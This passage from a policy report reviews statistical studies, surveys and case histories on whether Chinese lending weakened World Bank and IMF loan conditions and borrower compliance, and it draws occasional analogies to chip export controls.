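China does not choose its borrowers at random, so the link between its aid and the World Bank's conditions may have other causes. For example, a government facing a long list of Bank conditions has more reason to approach China, so the conditions could lead to the Chinese aid. Hernandez addresses this reverse causation by using the previous year's Chinese aid, reasoning that this year's conditions cannot change last year's commitments.

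The delay helps only partly, because loan negotiations take time and a government may know what the Bank will ask for well before it signs. But if heavy conditions drive borrowers to China, the data should show Chinese aid alongside more conditions, which would tend to hide a real effect of competition rather than create a false one.

A more serious problem is that a third factor could influence both lenders. If a country discovered oil, for example, Chinese lenders might become interested just as the government's finances improved and the World Bank saw less need for reform. The Bank would then impose fewer conditions as Chinese aid rose, even if nobody there had considered China. Hernandez's controls for growth, reserves and debt remove some of this bias, but they cannot capture everything that Chinese lenders and Bank staff know about a country's prospects. A stronger test would use changes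 in Chinese lending that had nothing to do with the borrower, such as those caused by a shift in Beijing's budget.

### Beyond Africa

Maroof tried to repeat Hernandez's study with better data but found that an accurate replication "proved impossible". The new dataset covered about 4,300 Chinese projects worldwide, compared with Hernandez's 1,952 in Africa, and identified those that had been suspended or cancelled. Maroof also counted prior actions and benchmarks separately, and distinguished Chinese aid from China's more commercial loans.

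In Africa, the effect is in the same direction as in Hernandez's results but smaller. A rise of one log unit in Chinese finance is associated with 0.06 fewer prior actions per project the next year. The reduction comes entirely from cheap Chinese loans and grants, while commercial lending has no significant effect. The bargaining formula would predict this difference, since a loan at market rates gives the borrower less reason to turn down the Bank.

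Chinese finance has no significant effect on benchmarks in Africa. This is what one would expect if competition explains the reduction in other conditions, because missing a benchmark cannot delay a borrower's money, so the borrower gains little by bargaining over it. If the Bank were instead asking less of countries with better prospects, it might have reduced benchmarks as well. But the test had only 62 observations, too few to rule out a modest change.

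Maroof finds that Chinese finance has no significant effect on prior actions across all 132 recipients, and concludes that Hernandez's result applies only to Africa, perhaps because China sends a larger share of its money there and the Bank faces stiffer competition.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. Maroof tested for a difference directly with a regression that let the effect of Chinese finance vary by region, and the effect in other regions did not differ significantly from that in Africa. In that regression, the effect in Africa was almost zero. The African result therefore depends on analysing the continent separately, which also lets income, debt and the other controls have different effects there.

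In *Pleasing the Principal*, a study of American influence on the Bank, Clark and Dolan (2021) found that borrowers who vote with the United States at the UN have to enact fewer reforms, and on fewer and softer issues. According to McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency*, a conference paper on the Bank's conditions, Clark and Dolan also found that Chinese aid does not affect how stringent those conditions are.

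### Whether the Bank believed that borrowers could leave

In the bargaining models, an alternative matters only if the buyer might really use it. McLean therefore looked for signs that a borrower could turn to China, and not just for Chinese money in general. The two signs are the number of Chinese projects the country already has and how closely its UN votes match China's, since China tends to give more cheap finance to governments that vote with it.

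Pakistan voted much as China did and received 280 Chinese projects, with new approvals every year. Argentina voted differently and had no Chinese projects until 2007. If both governments had told the Bank in 2006 that they might borrow from China, the Bank would have had good reason to believe Pakistan but not Argentina.

McLean analysed the conditions known as prior actions on World Bank projects from 2004 to 2017, after the Bank's reform. Borrowers with closer ties to China accepted fewer of them. McLean's coefficients imply that a country whose votes were one standard deviation further from China's would have about 17% more conditions, or between one and two more on an average project. Five extra Chinese projects in a year are associated with roughly 5% fewer conditions, or about half a condition on an average project.

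The reductions were mainly in conditions on public administration, public spending and the rule of law. These conditions often require governments to be more open or accept checks on their power, which can threaten an authoritarian leader's hold on office. One standard deviation more distance from China is associated with 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large difference given that loans with any such conditions have only about two. McLean found almost no relationship in six less sensitive subjects, such as finance, the environment and social development. The exception was rural and urban development, where countries that voted with China also had fewer conditions.

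The bargaining formula predicts this pattern, because the most burdensome conditions are the first a borrower can refuse when its outside option improves. Counting conditions understates the change, since dropping one very burdensome condition lowers the count by only one.

McLean's result could also have another explanation. A government that becomes more authoritarian may start voting with China and also resist demands for openness, even if it never expects a Chinese loan. McLean controls for how democratic the country is, but an index of democracy may miss or lag behind a change in a government's intentions. The evidence from project numbers is less open to this objection than the evidence from votes, but it is also weaker, because the result for the total number of conditions is significant only at the 10% level.

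### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies that have detailed estimates for China.

| | Hernandez | Maroof | McLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Africa | Africa, then 132 countries | Worldwide |
| Years of Chinese data | 2000–2012 | 2001–2014 | 2004–2017 |
| Measure of China's role | Amount of aid | Amount of aid and commercial loans | Number of projects, UN votes |
| Conditions counted | All | Prior actions and benchmarks, separately | Prior actions, in total and by subject |
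| Result | Fewer | Fewer in Africa, no clear change worldwide | Fewer, mainly on governance |

The period studied explains little of the disagreement between Hernandez and Maroof, because their Chinese data cover almost the same years. American influence does not explain it either, since Hernandez, Maroof and McLean all control for it, and it is Clark and Dolan's main subject. Ignoring American influence would make Chinese influence harder to detect, because countries close to China at the UN tend to be far from the United States, and the Bank asks more of countries far from the United States.

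The measure of Chinese finance probably matters more. About 38% of the projects in McLean's source have no recorded amount, so a country with many Chinese projects can appear to receive little money. Errors of this kind usually push an estimate towards zero. They may help explain why McLean, who counted projects, found an effect worldwide and Maroof, who added up money, did not. The two measures have a correlation of only 0.43.

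The studies also differ in how they treat the number of policy fields that a loan's conditions cover. Hernandez and Maroof both hold it constant, since a broader loan naturally has more conditions. McLean treats a similar number as an outcome and finds that borrowers with more Chinese projects have conditions in fewer subjects. If the Bank responds to competition by dropping whole subjects, the controls in the first two studies remove part of the effect being measured.

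On balance, some borrowers probably got easier terms because they could turn to China. The effect was probably modest, and it is clearest in Africa and for conditions that threatened the government in power. The 15% figure is not a reliable estimate of its size.

Even a reliable figure for the Bank would not transfer directly to chips. Maroof cites the economist Axel Dreher, who argues that the Bank is under pressure to lend because its managers judge staff partly by how much of their region's money they lend. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill is under less pressure to sell, so it might concede less to customers when facing the same rival.

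### Concessions outside the loan terms

A lender can also compete by improving what it offers. McLean lists Alexandra Zeitz's 2021 study of Chinese competition and World Bank infrastructure funding among the work suggesting that established lenders adjusted their approach. The Bank could make its loans more attractive by financing more roads and power lines, without removing any conditions. In the bargaining formula, this raises A, the value of the supplier's offer, so the supplier can keep a condition that competition from the rival would otherwise force it to drop.

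The World Bank may also have become more generous in judging its projects' results. In January 2016, China and 56 other countries opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which offers loans with few conditions. Its founders include 27 World Bank borrowers, among them India and Indonesia. In *Strategic Evaluations*, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025) asked whether the World Bank then began to rate projects in these countries more highly.

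The argument starts from a problem that any supplier with several customers faces. If the Bank openly relaxed its conditions for the founders, other borrowers would notice and might threaten to leave too. Project ratings attract little attention abroad, but governments care about them because politicians can advertise a good rating at home and, for the poorest countries, ratings are part of the formula that sets how much cheap credit they get.

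The study covers 3,192 projects that the Bank evaluated between 2007 and 2020. Staff rate each completed project on a six-point scale. After 2016, ratings for AIIB founders rose by about 0.11 points relative to those of other countries. The increase was around 0.2 points for projects financed by the Bank's fund for poor countries, where ratings affect future funding, and close to zero for other projects. Countries that joined the AIIB later did not receive higher ratings.

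Two further results suggest favouritism, though neither proves it. The marks for the borrower's performance rose, while those for the Bank's own work on the same projects did not change significantly. The second result comes from an independent unit inside the Bank, which reviews every rating and lowers nearly 30% of them. If staff had inflated the founders' marks, a strict reviewer should have lowered those marks more often. The unit's desk reviews did not, but its more thorough field reviews gave stronger evidence of leniency towards the founders.

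The effect is small, and for the full sample it is significant only at the 10% level. The effect on whether a project was rated satisfactory at all is even less clear, so most of the movement was between neighbouring grades. The founders also chose to join the AIIB, and their projects may have improved after 2016 for other reasons. Qian and colleagues interviewed three World Bank economists about their theory. Two found it plausible, and one of them said that lending staff under pressure might "relax certain standards to justify additional lending". The third, who had left the Bank, knew of no case in which relations with a government had affected a rating.

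A government that controls chip exports could make a similar concession by accepting weaker evidence that a data centre checks its customers, without changing the rule itself. Anyone comparing the published terms before and after would see no difference.

Some borrowers took business elsewhere. Qian and colleagues report that the yearly number of new World Bank infrastructure projects in the founder countries was more than 20% lower in the AIIB's first three years than before. The lost projects do not appear in a count of loan conditions. If they would have carried the heaviest conditions, the average for the remaining projects would fall even if the World Bank had not softened its terms. If the borrowers who left were those with the lightest conditions, the average would rise and could hide a real concession. Studies that look only at completed loan agreements therefore cannot show whether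 a lender is asking for less or has lost the borrowers most reluctant to accept its conditions.

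## Statistical studies of whether borrowers comply less

A government can agree to a lender's conditions, take the money and then ignore the conditions. If this happens more often once China starts lending, the older lender has lost leverage even though its loan agreements look the same. But borrowers also broke conditions when China lent very little, and lenders often paid them anyway, so a rival's effect has to be measured against that earlier record.

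### Weak enforcement before China lent much

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 structural adjustment programmes, under which governments received loans in return for economic reforms. He measured the share of the promised money that lenders paid out while the reforms were due. If lenders had enforced their conditions, governments that reformed would have received a larger share than those that did not. Some governments did carry out their reforms, but Svensson found no correlation between reform and the share paid.

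Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, argues that the way aid agencies budget leads them to pay for reforms they did not get. A parliament or head office first sets aside a sum for a country or project, and a manager decides later whether to pay it out. By then the money usually has no other use, so the manager gains nothing by withholding it, and unspent money may lead to a smaller budget the next year. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, only 2% of staff in one set of interviews thought promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. In many of Sida's country departments, up to 40% of the year's payments went out in the last two months of the budget cycle.

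In the bargaining models, a supplier hesitates to cut off a buyer because a rival would replace the supply. Svensson's aid managers hesitated even when the borrower had no other lender. He proposed that a lender promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each had performed. Paying a government that had broken its conditions would then mean paying less to one that had kept them. A chip maker with customers waiting already faces this trade-off when it decides whom to supply.

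Lenders also knew little about what borrowers did with the money. In the early 1990s, Uganda's government paid primary schools a grant, funded largely by donors, for costs other than wages. The World Bank helped monitor the grant as part of an adjustment programme, and the central accounts showed regular payments. Svensson and Ritva Reinikka then surveyed 250 schools and found that only 13% of the money had reached them between 1991 and 1995. The rest had gone to private individuals or local politics. The government then began publishing the amounts and dates of payments in newspapers so that parents and head teachers could complain. By 2001, schools were getting about 80% of what the government owed them, and the newspaper campaign accounted for a significant part of the improvement.

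Uganda's central accounts resemble the customer list a data centre might send to its chip supplier. The list contains only what the operator reports, so the supplier needs another source to find out who actually uses the chips.

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 reform programmes and concluded that success or failure depended on politics inside the borrowing country. Some measures of the lender's effort were closely correlated with success, but the correlation disappeared once they accounted for reverse causation. A lender might, for instance, assign more staff to a government it already expects to reform.

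Conditions did influence borrowers in some countries. Montinola (2010) found that aid from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promoted fiscal reform, but only in more democratic countries. This matters for measuring a rival lender's effect, because a rival can only reduce compliance that already exists.

In the earlier example of an operator that rents its chips, a breach had a 50% chance of ending the supply, and a rival's offer cut the most the operator would pay to comply from 37.5 to 12.5. If the chance were only 10%, that maximum would be 7.5 before the rival arrived and 2.5 afterwards. The operator would then ignore a condition that costs 20 to meet, with or without a rival. Studies of Chinese lending should therefore find the largest drop in compliance where Western lenders used to enforce their conditions strictly.

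### Compliance with World Bank projects in Africa

Most studies of China's effect on conditionality count the conditions in loan agreements. Watkins (2022), in *Undermining conditionality?*, instead examined whether governments kept to their agreements, using World Bank projects in 42 sub-Saharan African countries from 2000 to 2014. The United States committed $106 billion of official finance to the region in that period and China committed a similar amount, so African governments had a substantial alternative to Western money. The region also had the world's worst record of compliance with World Bank agreements, with governments complying on an average of 60% of projects in 2014.

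Watkins measures compliance by the ratings that the Bank's own evaluators give the government's performance. The evaluators base their ratings on a project's completion report or, for some projects, a more thorough assessment. Where a project has several ratings, Watkins uses the most recent. The ratings cover more than the policy reforms that studies of loan conditions usually count, because project agreements contain many kinds of duties, such as keeping proper accounts.

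Ratings depend on evaluators' judgement, and the Bank has reasons to be generous. Qian and colleagues found signs that the Bank later favoured governments that had helped to found the AIIB, particularly when rating the borrower's own performance. If evaluators in Watkins's period were lenient towards governments with Chinese loans, the ratings would hide some of the drop in compliance. Softer terms would also hide some of it, because governments can more easily meet fewer or lighter conditions.

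Watkins found that governments that received more Chinese development assistance were less likely to comply with their World Bank agreements. Watkins used a fixed-effects logit model, which suits outcomes with only two values and relies on changes within each country. The result therefore cannot arise merely because governments with permanently weak administrations also borrow heavily from China. The finding held when Watkins measured Chinese assistance in other ways, such as averaging it over the three years before a project ended.

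Watkins suggests that Chinese money affects both sides of the agreement. The borrower depends less on Western donors, so it has less to lose if they stop paying. The donors find it harder to commit themselves to enforcement, so the borrower has less reason to believe their threats. Ratings of the borrower's performance cannot separate these two explanations. If borrowers simply have less to lose, compliance could fall even while the Bank suspends payments as readily as before, whereas if its threats have become less believable, it should also be suspending payments less often after a breach.

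Compliance could also fall because new projects take up officials' time. The median recipient country already had 23 official donors in 2000, according to figures that Svensson cites, and Tanzania's government had to write about 2,000 reports for donors and receive more than 1,000 of their delegations every year. Donors also hired away talented civil servants, sometimes at ten times their government pay. A ministry that takes on a large Chinese project may neglect its World Bank projects because it has run out of competent staff. Compliance would then fall without the government gaining any bargaining power, and the same project funded by Norway would have the same effect.

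Comparing Chinese-funded projects with similar projects from Western donors could separate these explanations. Western projects also burden officials, but Western donors are less likely to rescue a government that breaks its agreement with the Bank. If only Chinese projects reduced compliance, leverage would be the better explanation.

### When the Soviet Union stopped competing

The end of the Cold War allows a test of what happens when a rival leaves. Until then, an African government that fell out with Western donors might get money and weapons from the Soviet Union. If that alternative weakened Western conditions, they should have gained force once it was gone.

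Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, examined whether this happened with democracy. Dunning thought many researchers had overlooked the donors' own motives while they argued about moral hazard, the possibility that aid discourages reform by protecting governments from the consequences of bad policy. During the Cold War, Western governments wanted allies, and withdrawing aid from a dictator risked losing one, so their demands for democratic reform were hard to believe. After the Soviet Union collapsed, losing an ally mattered less, and they could carry out their threats to withdraw aid.

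An earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa, covering 1975 to 1997, had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy. Dunning reanalysed it and found that the effect came entirely from the years after the Cold War. In 2010, David Bearce and Daniel Tirone similarly found that Western aid promoted economic reform only after 1990, when donors had less strategic reason to keep paying governments that refused to change.

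Evidence from the Soviet collapse is particularly useful because African governments did not cause the collapse, whereas a government may borrow from China because it dislikes Western conditions. The drawback is that much else changed at the same time. Soviet allies lost their income and arms, one-party rule lost much of its appeal, and opposition movements in many countries gained confidence.

Dunning's result is less open to this objection than a simple comparison of Africa before and after 1990, because it concerns the relationship between aid and democracy. A wave of democratisation that affected all countries equally would not create that relationship. But donors may have begun to reward governments that were already becoming more democratic. Aid would then be correlated with democracy even if no government had reformed to get it. Any study of this question has to separate those rewards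 from the effect of the donors' demands.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the rival's departure. The Soviet collapse removed both the borrower's alternative and the donor's main reason for tolerating bad behaviour. Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) suggests that the donor's motives had an effect of their own. In data for 1973 to 2010, aid reduced the chance of democratic change during the Cold War but not, on average, afterwards. However, undemocratic governments of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change after the Soviet Union had gone.

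In the bargaining models, a supplier loses more by cutting off a strategically important buyer, so the threat to do so can fail even if no rival could replace the supply. The same could happen with chips if the US government came to value a country as an ally, or as a long-term user of American technology, more than it valued the conditions attached to the chips.

### Democracy and economic reform under Chinese lending

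If Western aid conditions gained force once the Soviet Union was no longer a rival donor, they should have lost some when China became one. Li's *Does conditionality still work?* (2017) argued that Western donors had become less able to promote democracy in Africa because China offered governments an alternative without political conditions. In *Aid curse with Chinese characteristics?*, Brazys and Vadlamannati linked Chinese development finance to weaker economic reform in recipient countries.

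These findings fit the pattern from the Cold War, but they are less direct evidence about compliance than Watkins's. A country can become less democratic, or adopt worse economic policies, without breaking any agreement with a lender. Slower reform could mean that the government broke its commitments, that Western lenders asked for less, or that the government stopped borrowing from them. An index of democracy or economic policy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it can show that outside influence has weakened but not how.

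Chinese money might also affect reform directly. A government with new roads and a growing economy may face less pressure from its own voters to change its policies, so it might reform more slowly even if it had never received a Western loan.

### Governments that seek lenders with fewer conditions

All the studies of Chinese lending are hard to interpret because governments partly choose their lenders. Governments that dislike conditions have the most reason to approach China and are also the most likely to break the conditions they have accepted elsewhere. Low compliance and Chinese loans would then appear together even if the loans had no effect on compliance.

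Comparing compliance between China's borrowers and other governments can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 willing governments comply on 80% of their projects and 50 reluctant ones comply on 40%, and all have the same number of projects. China lends to 40 of the reluctant governments and 10 of the willing ones, and none of them changes its behaviour. Compliance is then 48% among China's borrowers and 72% among the others, a gap of 24 percentage points that Chinese lending did not cause.

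Yoon's *Growth in the Shaded Sun* (2024) offers evidence that governments do sort themselves in this way, using data on projects in more than 110 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. Where corruption was one standard deviation higher, China's share of development finance was 7.9 percentage points higher. More corrupt countries had more and larger Chinese projects. They also had fewer projects from Western donors, though the size of those projects was not significantly related to corruption.

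Price cannot explain the preference, because Chinese loans usually carry higher interest rates. In Yoon's model, a government chooses between cheap Western finance with close monitoring and more expensive Chinese finance with looser monitoring. Its choice depends on how much it values money it can divert for its own use compared with money that benefits the public.

Suppose that a Chinese loan costs the public $15 more in interest than a Western one and lets officials divert an extra $20 from the project. The public loses $35 and the officials gain $20, so a government takes the Chinese loan only if it values a diverted dollar at more than 1.75 times a public dollar. A corrupt government will pay much more interest to avoid the monitoring that comes with the Western loan, which hardly burdens an honest one. Similarly, a data-centre operator with many barred customers has much more reason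 than one with none to pay extra for chips that come without customer checks.

Causation could also run the other way, from Chinese finance to corruption. Yoon distinguishes how much money a government wants to divert from how much it diverts, and corruption surveys come closer to measuring the amount diverted. Wanting to divert more leads a government to choose Chinese finance, and lighter monitoring then allows it to do so. The figure of 7.9 points may therefore combine sorting with the effect of lighter monitoring.

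Governments that publish less about their finances also get more of their official credit from China relative to Western lenders. They may be avoiding Western demands for openness, or Chinese lenders may prefer borrowers that will keep a contract confidential. In either case, the countries that receive Chinese money already differed from the rest before they received it. Type of government seems to have less influence on who borrows from China, since several studies have found no systematic tendency for autocracies to borrow more from it than democracies do. Prior differences between borrowers are therefore a somewhat less serious problem for Li's results on democracy than for research on corruption or financial management.

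Borrowers that leave also distort the figures. If 20 of the 50 reluctant governments in the example stop borrowing from the World Bank, their projects drop out of its ratings. Average compliance among the remaining borrowers rises from 60% to 65%, even though no government complies more than before.

### Results that survive the selection problem

Watkins compares each country with itself over time, which controls for any constant reluctance to comply but not for changes of government. If a new president dislikes outside scrutiny, the country may turn to China and neglect its World Bank agreements in the same year, without either causing the other.

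To address such cases, Watkins also uses an instrumental variable, something that affects how much Chinese money a country receives but should have no other connection with its compliance. The instrument relies on differences between countries in how likely they are to receive Chinese aid. Instruments of this type combine those differences with yearly changes in how much China can lend. When China has more to lend, its regular borrowers tend to receive most of the increase, whatever their governments have recently decided about the World Bank. If compliance then falls more among regular borrowers than occasional ones, a change of president in one country is an unlikely explanation. The negative effect on compliance remained in this test.

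The method can still give a wrong result if something else affected regular and occasional borrowers differently as Chinese lending grew. Commodity prices could have done so. They rose sharply in the 2000s, so an oil or copper exporter that borrowed regularly from China would also have earned more from its exports, and could have ignored the World Bank's conditions even without the Chinese loans. A better outside option would still have weakened the conditions, but that option would have been export earnings rather than Chinese lending.

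Despite this, Watkins's result is the best evidence that a rival lender reduces compliance, because it measures what borrowers did after signing and does not depend only on which governments chose China. The Cold War findings also hold up despite the selection problem, but the loss of a rival coincided with a change in what Western governments wanted, and the two effects cannot be separated. The evidence on economic reform is weaker, because governments that oppose reform have an obvious motive to seek Chinese finance.

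None of these findings suggests that compliance collapsed. The positive effect of aid on democracy that Dunning found after the Cold War was small, so a new rival had little to undo. Watkins's "strong support" for the hypothesis refers to statistical confidence, which is possible even when an effect is modest. African governments were still complying on 60% of their World Bank projects in 2014, after years of heavy Chinese lending. Even if they would have complied on every project without China, it could have lowered the regional average by at most 40 percentage points. The true figure is probably far smaller, because governments were breaking conditions, and still getting paid, before China had much to lend them.

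## Surveys, experiments and case histories of borrowing governments

The statistical studies treat a condition as a burden that a government would escape if another lender let it. Surveys can test whether officials see conditions that way. Interviews and case histories can show why a government chose one lender over another, although people may misremember their reasons or not want to admit them.

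### A choice experiment in 141 countries

In *Dueling Aid Regimes* (2022), Blair, Custer and Roessler asked officials and other influential people in 141 low- and middle-income countries to choose between imaginary aid projects. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, ran the survey in mid-2020, and 3,641 people completed the experiment. About 48% worked in government or sat in parliament. The rest came from civil society groups, universities, companies and the local offices of aid donors.

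A Chinese loan may be quick, free of policy conditions, tied to Chinese contractors and more expensive than a World Bank loan, so a government's decision to sign it doesn't show which of these features the government wanted. A conjoint experiment can separate the effects of different features. Each person read descriptions of three pairs of projects and chose one project from each pair. The projects differed in seven features, which the researchers varied at random. Projects with anti-corruption audits were therefore as likely as those without to be grants, to be large or to build roads, so if people chose the audited projects more often, the audits were the reason.

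This design separates the effect of conditions from that of price, because the terms ranged from a grant to a commercial loan secured on natural resources. The descriptions never named the lender, so feelings about it could not affect the results. The design cannot measure the value of speed, because the descriptions included no timetable.

The table shows how much a feature changed the chance that someone would choose a project.

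| Feature | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Commercial loan secured on resources | +20 |
| 20-year loan at 2% | Commercial loan secured on resources | +13 |
| 10-year loan at 8% | Commercial loan secured on resources | No clear change |
| Anti-corruption audits | No project rules | +13 |
| Environmental rules | No project rules | +10 |
| Labour rules | No project rules | +6 |
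| Published terms | Unpublished terms | +10 |
| Free choice of contractors | Contractors from the donor country | +7 |
| Roads and bridges | Civil society or tax collection | +6 |
| $500 million | $100 million | +2 |
| Economic policy conditions | No policy conditions | +2 |
| Social policy or democracy conditions | No policy conditions | No clear change |

These officials were roughly indifferent to policy conditions, which a government must meet to receive the money, but they clearly preferred projects with rules about how the work is done. An audit added as much appeal as replacing a resource-backed commercial loan with a 2% loan. People who worked for governments answered much like everyone else, and the pattern was the same for infrastructure projects.

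Blair and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most officials get no share of diverted money, so they lose nothing if an auditor stops the diversion. Rules can also protect a country from its lender. Such a condition benefits the buyer, so its cost to the buyer in the bargaining formula is negative. The supplier needs no leverage to impose it, and a rival that leaves it out is making a worse offer. A cloud company's head office might similarly welcome outside audits that stop a local manager from renting chips to barred customers.

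The researchers also compared whole packages in a forced choice between two projects, where the average project wins half the time. A typical Chinese project, which is large, tied, unpublished and free of conditions, would win 45% to 50% of the time, depending on the statistical model. A typical project from the older donors would win about 70% of the time, despite being smaller and not building infrastructure. The calculation favors China because it treats the Chinese project as a grant, while most Chinese money comes as loans.

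Yet 98 governments each accepted more than $1 billion in Chinese finance between 2000 and 2017. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment, which always offered two projects. A minister who prefers an audited road project may still accept an unaudited one if nobody offers the audited one.

The results also depend on who answered. The survey reached 84,090 inboxes, and only 4.3% of recipients completed the experiment. Blair and colleagues weighted the answers by gender, country and type of employer, but weighting by these traits cannot correct for differences in attitude between people who answer an American university's survey and people who ignore it. No presidents or prime ministers took part, though they often make the final decision on large loans.

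Respondents in more corrupt countries had almost the same preferences as respondents elsewhere, although Yoon found that China supplies a larger share of those countries' development finance. Both findings could be correct if the few people who gain from loose monitoring also choose the lender. Regime type made a small difference. People in autocracies were five percentage points less likely to favour anti-corruption audits and three points less likely to favour conditions on democracy and human rights.

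In the experiment, an extra $400 million raised a project's appeal by only two percentage points, which is another reason for caution. A finance minister deciding about real money would surely give it more weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence that officials see some conditions as benefits than of how much money they would give up to get them.

### What donor officials noticed

Swedlund (2017), in *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?*, surveyed the officials who run donor agencies' programmes in 15 African countries and negotiate on the agencies' behalf. Of the 49 who answered anonymously, 20% said the possibility of Chinese money reduced their agency's bargaining power, 47% said it did not and 33% were unsure.

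Officials in countries with more Chinese finance were hardly more likely to report a loss of power. An increase in Chinese finance worth 1% of national income was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the chance of reporting a loss, with a margin of error from a one-point fall to a three-point rise. On a scale from zero to ten, the officials rated how much their agencies considered China in aid negotiations at 3.2 on average. For decisions about future aid, multilateral lenders such as the World Bank averaged 5.0 and national agencies 2.3.

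These answers do not rule out the modest effects found in the statistical studies. An official who negotiates a few loans a year could easily miss a change of half a condition per project, the size of the effect McLean linked to extra Chinese projects. Swedlund acknowledges that some officials may also have been reluctant to admit that their agency had lost influence.

Swedlund also conducted more than 100 interviews in Ghana, Tanzania and Uganda between 2012 and 2015, and found that China and the older donors mostly paid for different things. Chinese money went to dams, roads, pipelines and factories, usually through Chinese state companies. The older donors spent the largest share of their aid on social services such as health and education. Tanzania received more than 25 times as much from them as from China between 2000 and 2011, and in 2011 their aid equalled 44% of its central government's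 spending. Tanzania's government could not threaten to replace that aid with a Chinese pipeline loan, because the loan would not pay for clinics.

China was often not a rival supplier in this report's sense, because it did not offer the same good. Lending totals also suggest that few borrowers left the development banks. Humphrey and Michaelowa (2019), in *China in Africa*, found that the total these banks lent to each country changed little over time, regardless of China's activity there.

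Large infrastructure projects were the exception. There, Swedlund found, China was a fierce competitor, and many African governments preferred its offer.

In all three countries, foreign investment was also growing, and oil or gas had given the government its own income or the prospect of it. A donor official in Ghana said the government "could run the country without us". Donors would have lost leverage there even without Chinese loans. Because China seeks out growing economies, its arrival tends to coincide with this loss even where it is not the cause. The statistical studies have the same problem.

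### What borrowing governments reported

Borrowers gave a more mixed account. *An age of choice for development finance* (Prizzon, Greenhill and Mustapha, 2016) brought together nine country studies by the Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a London think tank. ODI researchers interviewed nearly 200 government officials in Cambodia, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Laos, Senegal, Uganda, Vietnam and Zambia, along with donors and civil society groups.

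Interviewees in Cambodia, Ethiopia and Uganda thought that new lenders, especially China, had strengthened their government's position, but they described different effects. ODI heard that Cambodia planned to stop borrowing from the World Bank for infrastructure because of conditions on land rights. Ethiopia's government could adopt economic policies that the Bank and the IMF would normally have resisted, so the lenders had in effect asked for less. Ugandan interviewees said that their government could pay less attention to donors' concerns about governance, which is closer to weaker compliance.

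Cambodia's threat to leave was believable. Chinese support there grew from about $30 million in 2003 to $722 million in 2012. The government also cancelled a 2012 meeting at which donors were to review its progress on conditions, and some interviewees attributed the cancellation to disputes with the World Bank.

However, the amount of Chinese money did not reliably predict the effect. China was financing 90% of a $4 billion railway in Kenya, yet ODI found no strong evidence that this had helped the government bargain with the older donors. Interviewees in Uganda, which received much less from China, did report that Chinese money had helped in this way. In Laos, where China was the main new lender, officials sometimes favoured support from neighbouring countries to stay on good terms with them rather than to escape conditions.

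Interviews are a weak test of bargaining power, since officials have reason to make their government look independent and donors have reason to make themselves look influential. ODI also chose stable countries, which may have had more freedom to pick their lenders than governments in crisis. The interviews are better evidence of what officials disliked about conditions, and many complained about delay.

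### Delay as part of the price

*The age of choice* (Greenhill, Prizzon and Rogerson, 2013), the first report in the ODI series, found that governments in Cambodia, Ethiopia and Zambia made speed a priority. One interviewee in Ethiopia said the government had turned down cheap loans for more expensive Chinese ones because the cheap loans were taking too long and their safeguards were too burdensome. Kenyan officials told ODI that cheap and commercial loans often cost about the same once they counted the delays.

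An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose a $100 million road would be worth $10 million a year to a country. A development bank charges 2% interest and a Chinese bank 5%, so the Chinese loan costs $3 million more a year. If the Chinese-financed road opens four years sooner, the country gains $40 million, enough to cover the extra interest for 13 years. This ignores repayment of the principal and the fact that money received later is worth less.

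The difference in speed may be smaller than officials believe. Abdoulaye Wade, a former president of Senegal, claimed that a contract took five years to agree with the World Bank but three months with China. But a Ghanaian official told Swedlund that Chinese money for one project had taken almost two years to arrive, which was still faster than the World Bank.

Delay may explain why officials in AidData's experiment liked project rules while Ethiopia rejected loans that came with them. The officials were not told that an audit or an environmental rule might hold up the project. An official can want a clean, well-built road but refuse to wait four years for it. If delay is the reason, a lender could keep many of its conditions by processing them faster. A government that licenses chip exports could do the same, since a customer check that takes a week gives a buyer less reason to seek another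 supplier than one that takes six months.

Governments also avoided lenders' policy conditions by selling bonds to private investors, though at higher interest rates. According to ODI, these bonds typically ran for about ten years at yields of 5% to nearly 12%, while World Bank loans on its harder terms ran for up to 20 years at lower rates. Kenya raised $2 billion this way in 2014. Its officials valued the absence of governance conditions, but they also wanted more money than the older lenders would provide. Uganda decided that bonds were too expensive and risky. The bond market was therefore part of the outside option for some borrowers, and an estimate based only on Chinese lending would omit it.

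### Angola and the IMF

Angola is usually said to have chosen a $2 billion Chinese loan over an IMF programme simply to escape conditions. Swedlund says Angola broke with the IMF in 2005 and then signed the Chinese loans.

China offered its oil-backed credit while Angola was still talking to the IMF, and those talks do not seem to have ended in 2005. The news report that Swedlund cites for their end, "Angola calls a halt to IMF talks", appeared in March 2007. Angola apparently kept both options open for some time, as a borrower would if it wanted better terms from each lender.

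Swedlund notes that Angola's oil revenue may also have been enough without China, and that the government seems to have wanted Chinese construction firms and less dependence on selling oil to the United States. In Swedlund's view, the Chinese loans still made it easier to withdraw from the IMF talks. But a government with high oil income might have refused the IMF anyway.

Angola went back to the IMF in 2009, after the world oil price collapsed. Its alternative had depended on oil, which supplied the government's own income and secured the Chinese credit. When the price falls, a borrower that repays in oil must deliver more barrels for every dollar it owes, so the debt becomes harder to repay just as the government runs short of money. An outside option that allowed a government to end one negotiation can therefore be too weak to rely on in the next.

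Similarly, Ghana failed to raise the money it needed on international markets, then took a $918 million IMF credit in 2015 to support a programme of economic reform.

The older lenders did better in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the IMF had enough leverage to get the government to shrink its $9.2 billion agreement with China, but not enough to stop the deal. Swedlund gives the final total as $6.2 billion, with $3.2 billion for mining and $3 billion for infrastructure, so the $3 billion that Hernandez reports appears to be only the infrastructure part.

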